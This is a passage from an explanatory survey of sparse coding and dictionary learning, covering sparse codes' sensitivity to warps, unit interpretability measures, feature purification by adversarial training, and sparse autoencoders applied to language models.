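This matters for warps because similar atoms in a dictionary are often shifted or bent versions of each other, so removing some of one and adding some of its neighbour moves a stroke slightly. Seung tested this on ten pairs of strongly overlapping atoms by dividing the sum of each pattern's pixel values by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio averaged 0.66 for single atoms and 0.09 for the differences between them, which means that single atoms mostly add or remove ink, while the differences mostly move it.

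Combinations of many atoms can cancel far more completely than two can, so pairs explain only part of the effect. The code for the first MNIST digit had 122 active atoms, with overlaps of up to about 0.6, for which the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.6. The highest sensitivity for any direction in that image was 6.33, which a single pair would reach only with an overlap of 0.975.

### Why the same codes resist noise

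Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it spreads evenly over all 784 dimensions of the image. For the first digit, the code responds to changes in only 122 dimensions, one for each active atom. The noise in the other dimensions, about 84% of its squared length, doesn't affect the code as long as the same atoms stay active. If the sensitivity were 1 in each of the 122 dimensions, the overall sensitivity to noise would be √(122/784), or about 0.39. The code is much more sensitive in some of these dimensions, but each receives only a small share of the noise. Warps are concentrated in the more sensitive dimensions, and swaps are too, but to a lesser extent.

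A sparse code can therefore be stable under typical noise and unstable under a warp of the same size. A larger λ usually leaves fewer atoms active, so noise can affect the code in fewer dimensions. Seung found that sensitivity to noise fell as λ increased, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' results.

His findings don't contradict the stability theorem, because the theorem applies only to sufficiently sparse codes. Standard conditions require fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active atoms, where μ is the largest overlap between two atoms. With μ = 0.6, the limit is one active atom, and this code has 122. Sulam and colleagues' guarantee against attacks would not hold for this code either, because its atoms overlap too much.

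Seung also suggests two ways to reconcile his results with those of Paiton and colleagues. First, adversarial perturbations computed for an ordinary network often look like noise, and sparse codes are fairly insensitive to noise. Second, Paiton and colleagues measured robustness at the output of a trained classifier, which can learn to ignore some of the instability in the code.

### What the instability costs a classifier

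Seung tested this by training simple classifiers on four representations of MNIST: the pixels, the sparse codes, the hidden layer of the backpropagation network and the output of a network with random weights. The random network had two layers of 7,840 ReLU units and was not trained.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image, so its accuracy falls if a warp changes the representation a lot. It reached 97.5% accuracy on pixels. Sparse codes did markedly worse than pixels at every number of labels, from 1 to 3,000 per class, while the random network did about as well as pixels. Comparing only the directions of the codes, not their lengths, reduced the difference in accuracy between sparse codes and pixels but did not eliminate it.

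A linear classifier can learn to compensate, and with more than ten labels per class, sparse codes gave higher accuracy than pixels, which fits earlier reports that sparse coding helps recognition. But sparse codes never did better than the random network, and with few labels they did worse than pixels. Seung concludes that sparse coding may help a linear classifier simply by making the classes easier to separate linearly, which random features also do.

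The random network is a hard baseline to beat because it gives the linear classifier ten times as many features as the sparse code does. A random network with 784 outputs would be a closer comparison. The backpropagation network's hidden layer performed best in every test, but it had an advantage when labels were scarce because it had already learned from the full labelled training set.

### Pooling as a remedy

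Pooling replaces the outputs of several similar units with one combined value, such as their sum. In the running example, the small shift changed the code from (0.4375, 0.4375) to (0.5375, 0.3375), but the sum of the two weights is 0.875 in both cases. Summing completely removes the response to the difference between the atoms, while a change in the amount of ink still alters the sum. Taking the larger weight, another common form of pooling, would not have removed the effect of the shift, because the larger weight rises from 0.4375 to 0.5375.

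Pooling discards information about which of the two atoms was more active, which is harmful if that difference separates two classes. Pooling pairs of atoms also does little against the most sensitive directions, which involve many atoms at once. The groups have to match the ways images vary. Seung describes earlier work that pooled convolutional codes over neighbouring positions, and other work that learned how to pool from the way images change over time. He also considers penalising overlap between atoms, but expects this to be less effective in large dictionaries.

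In networks such as SDNet-18 and LCANets, the layers after the sparse code are trained on labels and could learn to combine units in a similar way. CIFAR-10-C includes an elastic transform, which is a form of warp, so it can directly test whether Seung's result carries over to deep networks. If it does, a sparse first layer should help less with elastic transforms than with noise, or even reduce accuracy. Dai and colleagues' experiments on noise don't answer this question, and an average over all 15 corruptions would not show the effect of elastic transforms separately.

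## Are the units of a sparse code easier to interpret?

Recognising a unit's atom doesn't guarantee that a person can correctly predict the unit's response to new images. People often call sparse coding interpretable because anyone can look at its atoms. An atom fitted to handwritten digits may resemble a pen stroke, which suggests that its unit detects that stroke. But Seung's results imply that slightly warping a digit can shift activity from one unit to another with a similar atom, although a person would see the same stroke.

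Researchers measure the interpretability of units in several ways, each of which can miss something:

| Measure | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at atoms | Draw each unit's weights as an image | How the encoder decides when the unit is active |
| Selectivity | Score how narrow a range of inputs strongly activates the unit | Whether a person would see what those inputs have in common |
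| Agreement with labelled concepts | Compare the active units with labels for the image | Patterns that nobody has labelled |
| Prediction by people | Show people example images for a unit and ask which of two new images activates it more | Moderate responses, and whether the unit affects the classification |

Only prediction by people tests understanding directly, and it is the most expensive of the four.

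### Why an atom doesn't show when its unit is active

A unit's output depends on the contrast of the image as well as on its pattern. In a one-pass encoder with a threshold of 0.3, the unit with the atom d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the running example outputs 0.7 when the input is identical to the atom. It also outputs 0.7 for the input (2, −0.25), where the negative value means darker than average. This input points 60° away from the atom, but it is twice as long, and the extra contrast makes up for the poor match.

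Paiton and colleagues make the same point about images. A high-contrast pattern with no orientation can activate a linear unit as strongly as a medium-contrast edge that matches the orientation of the unit's weights. They say people often mistakenly assume that a unit with oriented weights must be highly selective for orientation.

Inhibition corrects this error. In a sparse code, the input (0.6, 0.8) still gives the second unit an output of 0.7, but (2, −0.25) gives it zero, because d₁ accounts for nearly everything that d₂ matched. An atom is therefore a better guide to what its unit responds to in a sparse code than in a one-pass encoder.

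A drawing of a unit's atom is still an incomplete guide to its response, which also depends on the rest of the dictionary. For the input (1, 0.5), the second unit outputs 0.4375. If the dictionary gains a third atom, (0.894, 0.447), which points in the same direction as that input, the third unit outputs 0.818 and the other two output zero, although their atoms have not changed. A unit in a sparse code may be inactive because its pattern is absent or because another unit has already accounted for it, and a drawing of its atom doesn't distinguish these cases.

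Drawing atoms also works only in layers whose weights apply directly to pixels. In deeper layers, the weights combine the outputs of other units, so researchers have to infer what a unit responds to from the images that activate it.

### A dictionary compared with a convolutional autoencoder

In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) compared an LCA with a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns by backpropagation to rebuild its input. They expected competition between units to make the code easier to interpret, because only a few units would account for each part of an image.

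Both networks were trained on 1,000 colour information graphics, such as line graphs and bar charts, resized to 128 × 128 pixels. Each network had 128 filters of 16 × 16 pixels, applied every 4 pixels. Each filter therefore produced a 32 × 32 grid of outputs, called an activation map.

The autoencoder learned no recognisable filters at first, so Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise to its inputs and trained it to remove the noise. It learned edges and line segments when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Recognisable filters also appeared at 1.0, but training became unstable after about 120 passes through the data.

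Kim and colleagues then compared the networks in three ways:

- They picked out filters that looked alike in both networks, a red diagonal line and a blue one. In the autoencoder, both filters responded to almost any area of fine detail, and their activation maps were nearly identical. In the sparse code, each responded only where the image closely matched it.
- They encoded a single 16 × 16 patch. The sparse code used 5 of its 128 atoms, while all 128 filters in the autoencoder responded.
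- They measured the cross-correlation between activation maps over all 1,000 images, after scaling the weights to make the responses comparable. The mean was 29.54 for the sparse code and 420.80 for the autoencoder, about 14 times as high.

The red and blue lines are the most informative result, because anyone who looked only at the autoencoder's filters would have wrongly expected the two filters to respond to different things. However, the result comes from one pair of filters, chosen by eye and tested on one sample image.

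The other two results follow largely from sparsity itself. Kim and colleagues describe the one-pass encoder as a matrix multiplication, which almost never produces an exact zero, so every filter would respond regardless of what it had learned. Similarly, two units that are each active at 4% of positions, independently of each other, are active together at only 0.16%, so their cross-correlation would be low even if both atoms were meaningless patterns. Although the mean was low, the values varied considerably across images, with a standard deviation of 89.44 for the sparse code and 15.06 for the autoencoder.

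The two networks were trained on the same images and had the same number, size and spacing of filters, but they differed in the sparsity penalty and the added noise. Kim and colleagues do not report reconstruction errors, so one network may have preserved much more of each image than the other. Neither network classified anything, so they could not be matched on accuracy, and no participants tried to interpret the units. A one-pass sparse autoencoder with equally few active units would have been a more useful control, because it would have shown whether competition has any benefit beyond that of sparsity.

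### Selectivity with and without inhibition

Paiton and colleagues included a sparse autoencoder when they measured selectivity. They trained three networks, each with 256 input pixels and 768 units, on one million patches of natural images. The networks were a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with one-pass sigmoid units (whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1), and an LCA. All three learned oriented atoms.

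They then showed each network gratings, which are striped patterns that fill the image, at many orientations. They scored each unit by its circular variance, which has the standard formula

V = 1 − |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response to stripes at angle θ, and doubling the angle makes 0° and 180° count as the same orientation. Circular variance is 0 for a unit that responds to only one orientation and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all. A unit whose responses to stripes at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 has a circular variance of 0.5. If inhibition reduced the two intermediate responses to 0.1, its circular variance would fall to 0.17.

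The LCA units were more selective than the units of either other network. The sparse autoencoder is the closer comparison, since its training also favoured sparse codes but its units did not inhibit each other. However, the LCA network and the autoencoder had learned different weights, which could explain part of the difference in selectivity.

Paiton and colleagues removed this problem in a further experiment by giving linear units the same weights as the LCA. For each unit, they searched 100,000 natural image patches for those that produced at least half of the unit's maximum response. LCA units had fewer such patches than linear units, and the patches were closer in angle to the unit's atom. Adding more atoms made the LCA units slightly more selective and left the linear units about the same. Because the weights were identical, the difference must come from the encoder, which is consistent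 with the bent response surfaces described earlier.

But an LCA encoder has a threshold as well as inhibition, and a threshold alone reduces the number of patches that reach half of a unit's maximum output. If the largest dot product is 1, a linear unit reaches half its maximum for any patch with a dot product of at least 0.5. Subtracting a threshold of 0.3 lowers the maximum output to 0.7, so a patch must produce an output of 0.35, which requires a dot product of 0.65. One-pass units with the same weights and threshold would be a better control. Comparing an equal number of top patches for each unit would also work, because a threshold doesn't change their order.

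These experiments had no classification task, so they compared models with matched weights rather than matched accuracy. They are good evidence that an LCA's atoms describe its units better than the same atoms describe linear units. They do not show whether a person would find an LCA classifier easier to understand than an equally accurate ordinary network.

### Do active atoms agree with human categories?

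Labelled concepts are a more direct test of meaning than selectivity. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) applies sparse coding to embeddings from CLIP, a network that relates images to text. These embeddings are lists of numbers that represent images. Each atom in the dictionary represents one step down a hierarchy of categories. For example, the atom for the step from "bear" to "polar bear" is the difference between the embeddings of those two categories. The correct code for a picture of a cat might activate only the atoms for "animal", "mammal" and "cat".

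They measure precision, the share of active atoms that are correct, and recall, the share of correct atoms that are active. If the code for the cat picture activated "animal", "mammal" and "vehicle", its precision and recall would both be two thirds.

Nguyen and colleagues compared orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse coding algorithm, with their own hierarchical version. The standard algorithm repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the residual. The hierarchical version considers only subcategories of the category it chose last, and it follows several possible paths at once. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, the hierarchical version had higher precision and recall, with classification accuracy that they describe as comparable. It also had higher precision and recall than concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts to predict each concept directly.

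Sparsity alone therefore doesn't make the active atoms agree with human categories. Two sparse encoders can have similar accuracy but give explanations of different quality. The experiment can't show whether dictionary learning finds meaningful atoms, because Nguyen and colleagues built their atoms from the average embeddings of known classes. The scores also depend on an image's class, not on what is visible in it. If the atom for "polar bear" represents white fur, it counts as correct even for a photograph in which the fur is in shadow.

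### Can people predict a unit's response?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood 767 units from nine image networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. At least 63 participants completed the test for each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

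With natural photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were not easier to interpret on this measure. With natural reference images, unequal accuracy may therefore distort comparisons of interpretability less than comparisons of robustness. But with synthetic images, which an algorithm creates by adjusting pixels to raise a unit's activation, participants did worse overall, and their scores declined as the networks' accuracy rose.

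The 80% figure also applies only to extreme cases, because the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks using slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Participants' scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests.

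The harder tests would need adjusting for a sparse code. If a unit is active for only 4% of images, its activation at the 95th percentile is zero, so a participant would have to choose between two images that both leave it inactive. Drawing one of the two images from those that activate the unit would solve this.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether people understand sparsely active units better. For each unit, they calculated the average share of its activation map that was zero or negative, and the share of images for which the entire map was zero or negative. Neither measure was meaningfully related to participants' scores.

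This is the best available evidence against treating selectivity as a substitute for interpretability. A unit that is rarely active may still respond to several unrelated things. But none of the networks was a sparse coding network, so the result may not extend to units that compete. The scores are also noisy, which could hide a weak relationship between selectivity and interpretability. With 30 answers and a true score of 80%, the standard error for one unit is about 7 percentage points.

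The same test could compare an LCA classifier with an ordinary network of equal accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that about 86 units per network would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and used 84 units and 63 participants for each network. They paid $2.79 per participant, so comparing two networks would cost about $350, plus platform fees and pay for participants whose answers fail the quality checks. Kim and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues used cheaper measures.

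### Selective units aren't necessarily useful

A unit that people understand perfectly may still have little effect on a network's decisions. Ablation tests for this by switching the unit off and measuring the change in accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos's argument that interpretability research should test falsifiable hypotheses, and ablation is a way to do this. For example, if a unit in a digit classifier detects loops and the classifier relies on it, switching it off should cause errors mainly on 0, 6, 8 and 9.

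Selectivity for a pattern also differs from selectivity for a class. Paiton and colleagues measured how narrowly a unit responds to visual patterns. A unit that responds only to a short vertical stroke in one position is very selective for a pattern, but it could still be active for half of the digits.

Units that aren't selective for any one class can be essential. Suppose unit A is active for classes 1 and 2, unit B is active for classes 1 and 3, and neither is active for class 4. Together they distinguish all four classes, but switching off A would make class 1 look like class 3 and class 2 look like class 4. A selective unit may be dispensable because other units have similar atoms, or because it represents a detail irrelevant to the class. The latter is a particular risk in dictionary learning, which doesn't use labels.

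Ablation is done on a trained network, so it can't show whether the network would have learned equally well with less selective units. To test that, a researcher can add a term to the training loss that penalises or rewards selectivity, and compare the accuracy of the resulting networks. In the four-class example, a strong reward for class selectivity would push each unit to respond to a single class. Two such units could identify only two of the four classes, because both units would be inactive for the other two. Selectivity can therefore reduce accuracy when there are few units, although a large dictionary can accommodate more of it.

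### How adversarial training purifies features

Backpropagation can also learn units that resemble the atoms of a sparse code. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied how closely it does so, using artificial data that a sparse code would describe well. Each input is

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d perpendicular atoms, z is a code with about k non-zero entries, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, in which every atom has similar importance. A two-layer ReLU network learns to predict the label by gradient descent, starting from random weights.

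Allen-Zhu and Li proved that after ordinary training, the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly and many hidden units come close to a single atom. But each of these units also contains a little of every other atom. Leaving out constants, its weights are

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ᵢMᵢ

where the sum covers every atom except Mⱼ, and w*ᵢ is the importance of atom i for the label. They call this sum a dense mixture.

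Suppose d is 10,000, k is 28 and every w*ᵢ is 1 or −1. The unit then contains 0.0028 of each other atom. A natural input of length 1 uses only 28 atoms, so the mixture typically changes the unit's dot product with that input by about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 that uses all the atoms, with signs chosen to match the mixture, changes the dot product by 0.28, about 100 times as much. An attacker can therefore exploit the mixture even though it is almost undetectable on natural inputs.

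The mixture of atoms arises because gradient descent uses the labels. As in the earlier example of backpropagation, each update to a hidden unit is an error times an input. Every atom helps a little to predict the label, so the average update contains a little of every atom. Natural inputs barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training doesn't remove it, even with unlimited data. A network that starts with pure atoms also acquires a mixture if it is then trained on labels. This could affect networks such as SDNet-18, which train their dictionaries on labels by backpropagation. Ordinary dictionary learning doesn't use labels, so it should avoid the problem, although Allen-Zhu and Li don't analyse that case.

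Adversarial training removes the mixture because the perturbations point along it, and the resulting errors produce gradients that shrink it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this makes the network robust to perturbations up to a certain length while changing its weights only slightly. Their theorem applies to two-layer networks with very large d, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect in an ordinary image classifier.

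Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. They used each network's features as a dictionary and rebuilt 100 images by minimising a sparse coding cost. The reconstructions used fewer active elements when the features came from adversarially trained networks than when they came from ordinary ones. With features from an adversarially trained AlexNet, at most 4.05% of the elements were active on average. However, the networks were far from equal in accuracy. In the main ResNet-34 experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 65.5%.

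Purer features also produce clearer pictures. Allen-Zhu and Li found that simply adjusting an image to activate a unit more strongly produced recognisable patterns in adversarially trained networks but mostly meaningless ones in ordinary networks. In a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants shown synthetic reference images predicted the activity of units better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. With natural reference images, most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

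Dense mixtures would explain this pattern, because they strongly affect images made by following a unit's gradient but hardly affect its response to photographs. Adversarial training may therefore make a unit look much cleaner without making its usual behaviour much easier to predict. Both kinds of training use backpropagation, so the difference in purity comes from the training images, not the learning rule.

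## Does dictionary learning make language models more interpretable at equal performance?

Researchers can fit a dictionary to the activations of a trained language model, or they can train the model to be sparse from the start. Fitting a dictionary afterwards does not change the model or its accuracy. Researchers simply study the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the model's neurons. A model trained to be sparse may predict text less well than an ordinary one, so a fair comparison needs two models that perform equally well.

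Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to this list, called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters, the list has 512 numbers.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If only a few features are active for each token, the activations are sparse sums of these directions, and dictionary learning might find the directions.

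### Automated interpretability scoring

Zimmermann and colleagues could ask people about 767 image units, but dictionaries for language models have thousands or millions of units, so researchers use another language model as the judge. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure from OpenAI:

1. Collect passages of text that activate the unit.
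2. Give them to a language model and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give the description to a language model and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token of other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the unit's score.

Suppose a unit's activations on the words "The judge read the verdict aloud" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 6 and 0, and its description is "legal terms". A model given only the description might predict 0, 9, 0, 0, 9 and 0, which correlate at 0.99 with the actual activations. If the unit had responded only to "judge", the same prediction would score 0.63, so a description that is much too broad can still get a fair score.

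The choice of passages also affects the score. If some passages activate the unit strongly throughout and others barely activate it, a description can score well by separating the two groups, even if it doesn't help predict which words within a passage activate the unit most.

Newer studies usually replace the correlation with a yes-or-no test, in which a language model predicts from the description whether a passage activates the unit. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 on this test, whereas it gives a correlation of about 0, so scores from 2023 aren't comparable with later ones.

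### Learned units, neurons and random directions

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models. They compared SAE units with individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. They scored 150 units for each method.

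SAE units scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was hardly better than the other methods in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that units in later layers may be more complex and easier to explain by their effects on the model's output, which the scoring procedure ignores.

The scores were modest even in the early layers. The first five SAE units in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging 0.31. The units for the number 5 and the letter W scored highest. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" had the negative score, so it was worse than useless for predicting its unit.

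A second experiment tested whether the units affect the model's predictions. A language model should complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues replaced "Bob" with another name, ran the model on the altered sentence, and copied the activations of selected SAE units from that run into the run on the original sentence. They needed to change fewer SAE units than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence.

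A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This comparison is more informative than the one with PCA because both dictionaries had the same kind of encoder and learning rule. It suggests that sparsity itself helped isolate the parts of the activation that matter for this task.

### Dictionaries for larger models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. Some units responded to quite abstract concepts, such as errors in code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. A unit for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing a unit's activation could change the model's behaviour in a way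 that matched the unit's description.

Templeton and colleagues chose their first detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, so these don't represent the whole dictionary. Many units in the larger dictionaries were also dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead units made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with roughly 12 million live units out of 34 million. A few of the dead units may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

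### The cost of using the reconstruction

A sparse dictionary describes only part of a model's activations, whereas the neurons describe them completely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 dictionary units were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. More active units would account for more of the variance but would give a researcher more to interpret for each token.

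The missing part matters if the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) divide the resulting increase in loss by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers.

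Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction raises the loss to 3.2, and replacing them with zeros raises it to 11. The increases are 0.2 and 8, so the reconstruction recovers 1 − 0.2/8 = 97.5% of the loss. The percentage is this high because replacing a whole layer with zeros is so destructive. An increase of 0.2 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by 18%, which would be a large drop in performance for a language model. The increase in loss is therefore more useful than the percentage.

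A researcher can avoid this loss of performance by keeping the original activation and adding only the desired change. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they copied unit activations from an altered sentence into the original. For each selected unit, they added (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ to the residual stream, where fⱼ is the unit's atom and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its activations in the original and altered sentences. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction stays in place, so the model keeps working normally, but that part remains unexplained.

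The phrase "equal performance" can be misleading for a dictionary fitted after the model is trained. The model performs as well as before, but the part the dictionary describes would perform worse by itself.

### Dictionaries for random networks

If automated scores measure how well people can understand what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that hasn't learned anything. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on randomized versions, some of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As another control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

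For each SAE, 100 units were scored by giving a language model the unit's description and passages with some tokens marked, then asking whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the unit. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the scores for noise inputs were close to chance. The random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest size, which fits an earlier finding that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

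A transformer with random weights can't predict text, so it performs far worse than a trained one, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find units in it that look just as interpretable. This is probably because random layers still preserve a lot of information about the input. If every occurrence of "Tuesday" starts from the same vector, a random network will often produce similar activations for it, and an SAE can learn a unit that responds to the word. That unit is easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the transformer learned.

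Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models in how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 bits for a unit that responds to only one token and 3 bits for a unit that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Trained models therefore seem to have more abstract units in their later layers, which average interpretability scores don't reflect. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, though, since it was also consistently high for the noise inputs.

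Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model with a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. These are some of their results:

| SAE | Variance explained | Score for targeted edits |
|---|---|---|
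| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Atoms kept close to random starting directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Atoms fixed at random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The variance figures come from one type of SAE and the edit scores from another. An edit might be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. The edit score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.

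Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned meaningful units. The strongest support comes from SAEs whose atoms were kept close to their starting directions. Automated descriptions of these atoms had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training.

However, these atoms were much less random than they sound. Each one had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the constraint left plenty of room to learn from the data.

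The fully random controls did noticeably worse on reconstruction and edits. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the units had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. This agrees with the low scores for random directions in 2023, because in both cases a random projection determines what activates a unit. But when Korznikov and colleagues used the single most relevant unit to detect a concept, random atoms with a trained encoder reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as learned atoms. The encoder may therefore contribute more than the atoms to how interpretable the units look.

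Neither control proves that SAEs fail on trained models, and both groups of researchers say so. But a high automated score alone is weak evidence that a dictionary explains what a model has learned. An SAE should also beat versions of itself with random parts, and its units should differ from those found in a model with random weights.

### When a dictionary contains the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them in each sample. They gave every SAE the correct number of units and the correct average number of active units.

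When all 3,200 features were equally common, an SAE that keeps exactly the 20 largest values for each sample recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, which keeps an average of 20 values per sample across a batch, recovered only 3 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, which is more realistic, the first type recovered 43% and the other three types tested recovered 7–9%.

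A dictionary can explain most of the variance with few correct atoms because a small group of common features accounts for most activations. In the more realistic setting, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of activations. Rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error, so there is little pressure during training to learn them. This is a problem for anyone using a dictionary to look for rare but important behaviour.

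*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct atoms. If there are more units than features, many combinations of encoder and dictionary give zero error, and some contain none of the true features. Training can also get stuck at a bad solution. In the paper's simplest example, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One unit responds to both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other unit is dead. The gradient is zero, so training stops, although two correct atoms would give zero error.

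Their main analysis uses only the reconstruction error. Adding a penalty on the code rules out some of the wrong solutions. If all atoms have length 1, the penalty for a feature of length 1 is λ when the feature has its own atom and more than λ when several different atoms must combine to represent it. But the penalty also distorts dictionaries in a way that affects interpretation.

Suppose a model represents "animal" as the direction a and adds a perpendicular direction b for birds. A bird is then a + b, and other animals are just a. If the dictionary's atoms are a and b, a bird activates two units and has a penalty of 2λ. If an atom along a + b replaces b, that atom alone can represent a bird, with a weight of √2. The penalty for birds falls to 1.41λ, and the penalty for other animals stays at λ. The second dictionary is equally accurate and has a lower penalty, but its "animal" unit is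 inactive for birds.

Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes units harder to interpret, because a unit can match a simple description almost everywhere and still fail to match it in a whole category of cases. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never has a unit that is active only when another unit is. The "bird" unit in the example's first dictionary breaks this rule.

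Dorrell also explains why larger dictionaries split broad concepts into narrower ones. A unit for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, may become separate units for digits and letters. In theory, the splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own atom. Finding separate units for digits and letters doesn't show that the model lacks a general concept of base64, because the dictionary's objective would split that concept anyway.

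### One-pass and iterative encoders

The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the best code for an input and the code an SAE's one-pass encoder returns. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one layer of weights and one nonlinearity can't, in general, recover the correct sparse code. The theorem applies when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active together, and the correct code is recoverable in principle.

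Three atoms in a plane, 120° apart, show why. Every point in the plane is a sum of at most two of these atoms with positive coefficients, in exactly one way, so a perfect encoder could always find the correct code. To compute the first atom's coefficient correctly when the second atom is also active, the first unit needs encoder weights perpendicular to the second atom. The same weights must also be perpendicular to the third atom, for cases where that one is active. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both, so the unit's output must be wrong in some cases. An iterative encoder avoids the problem because it can subtract the contribution of whichever other atom is active.

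The theorem proves that the gap exists but not that it is large. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample. When every method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's codes correlated with the true codes over 10% better than the SAE's did. Sparse coding also learned more accurate atoms. In another test, every method used the true dictionary, so any difference must have come from the encoder. Starting from the SAE's code and improving it by iteration gave the best result.

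They then compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms: a standard SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and an LCA with 100 steps per batch.

| Encoder | Relative reconstruction error | Average active units | Dead units | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
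| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

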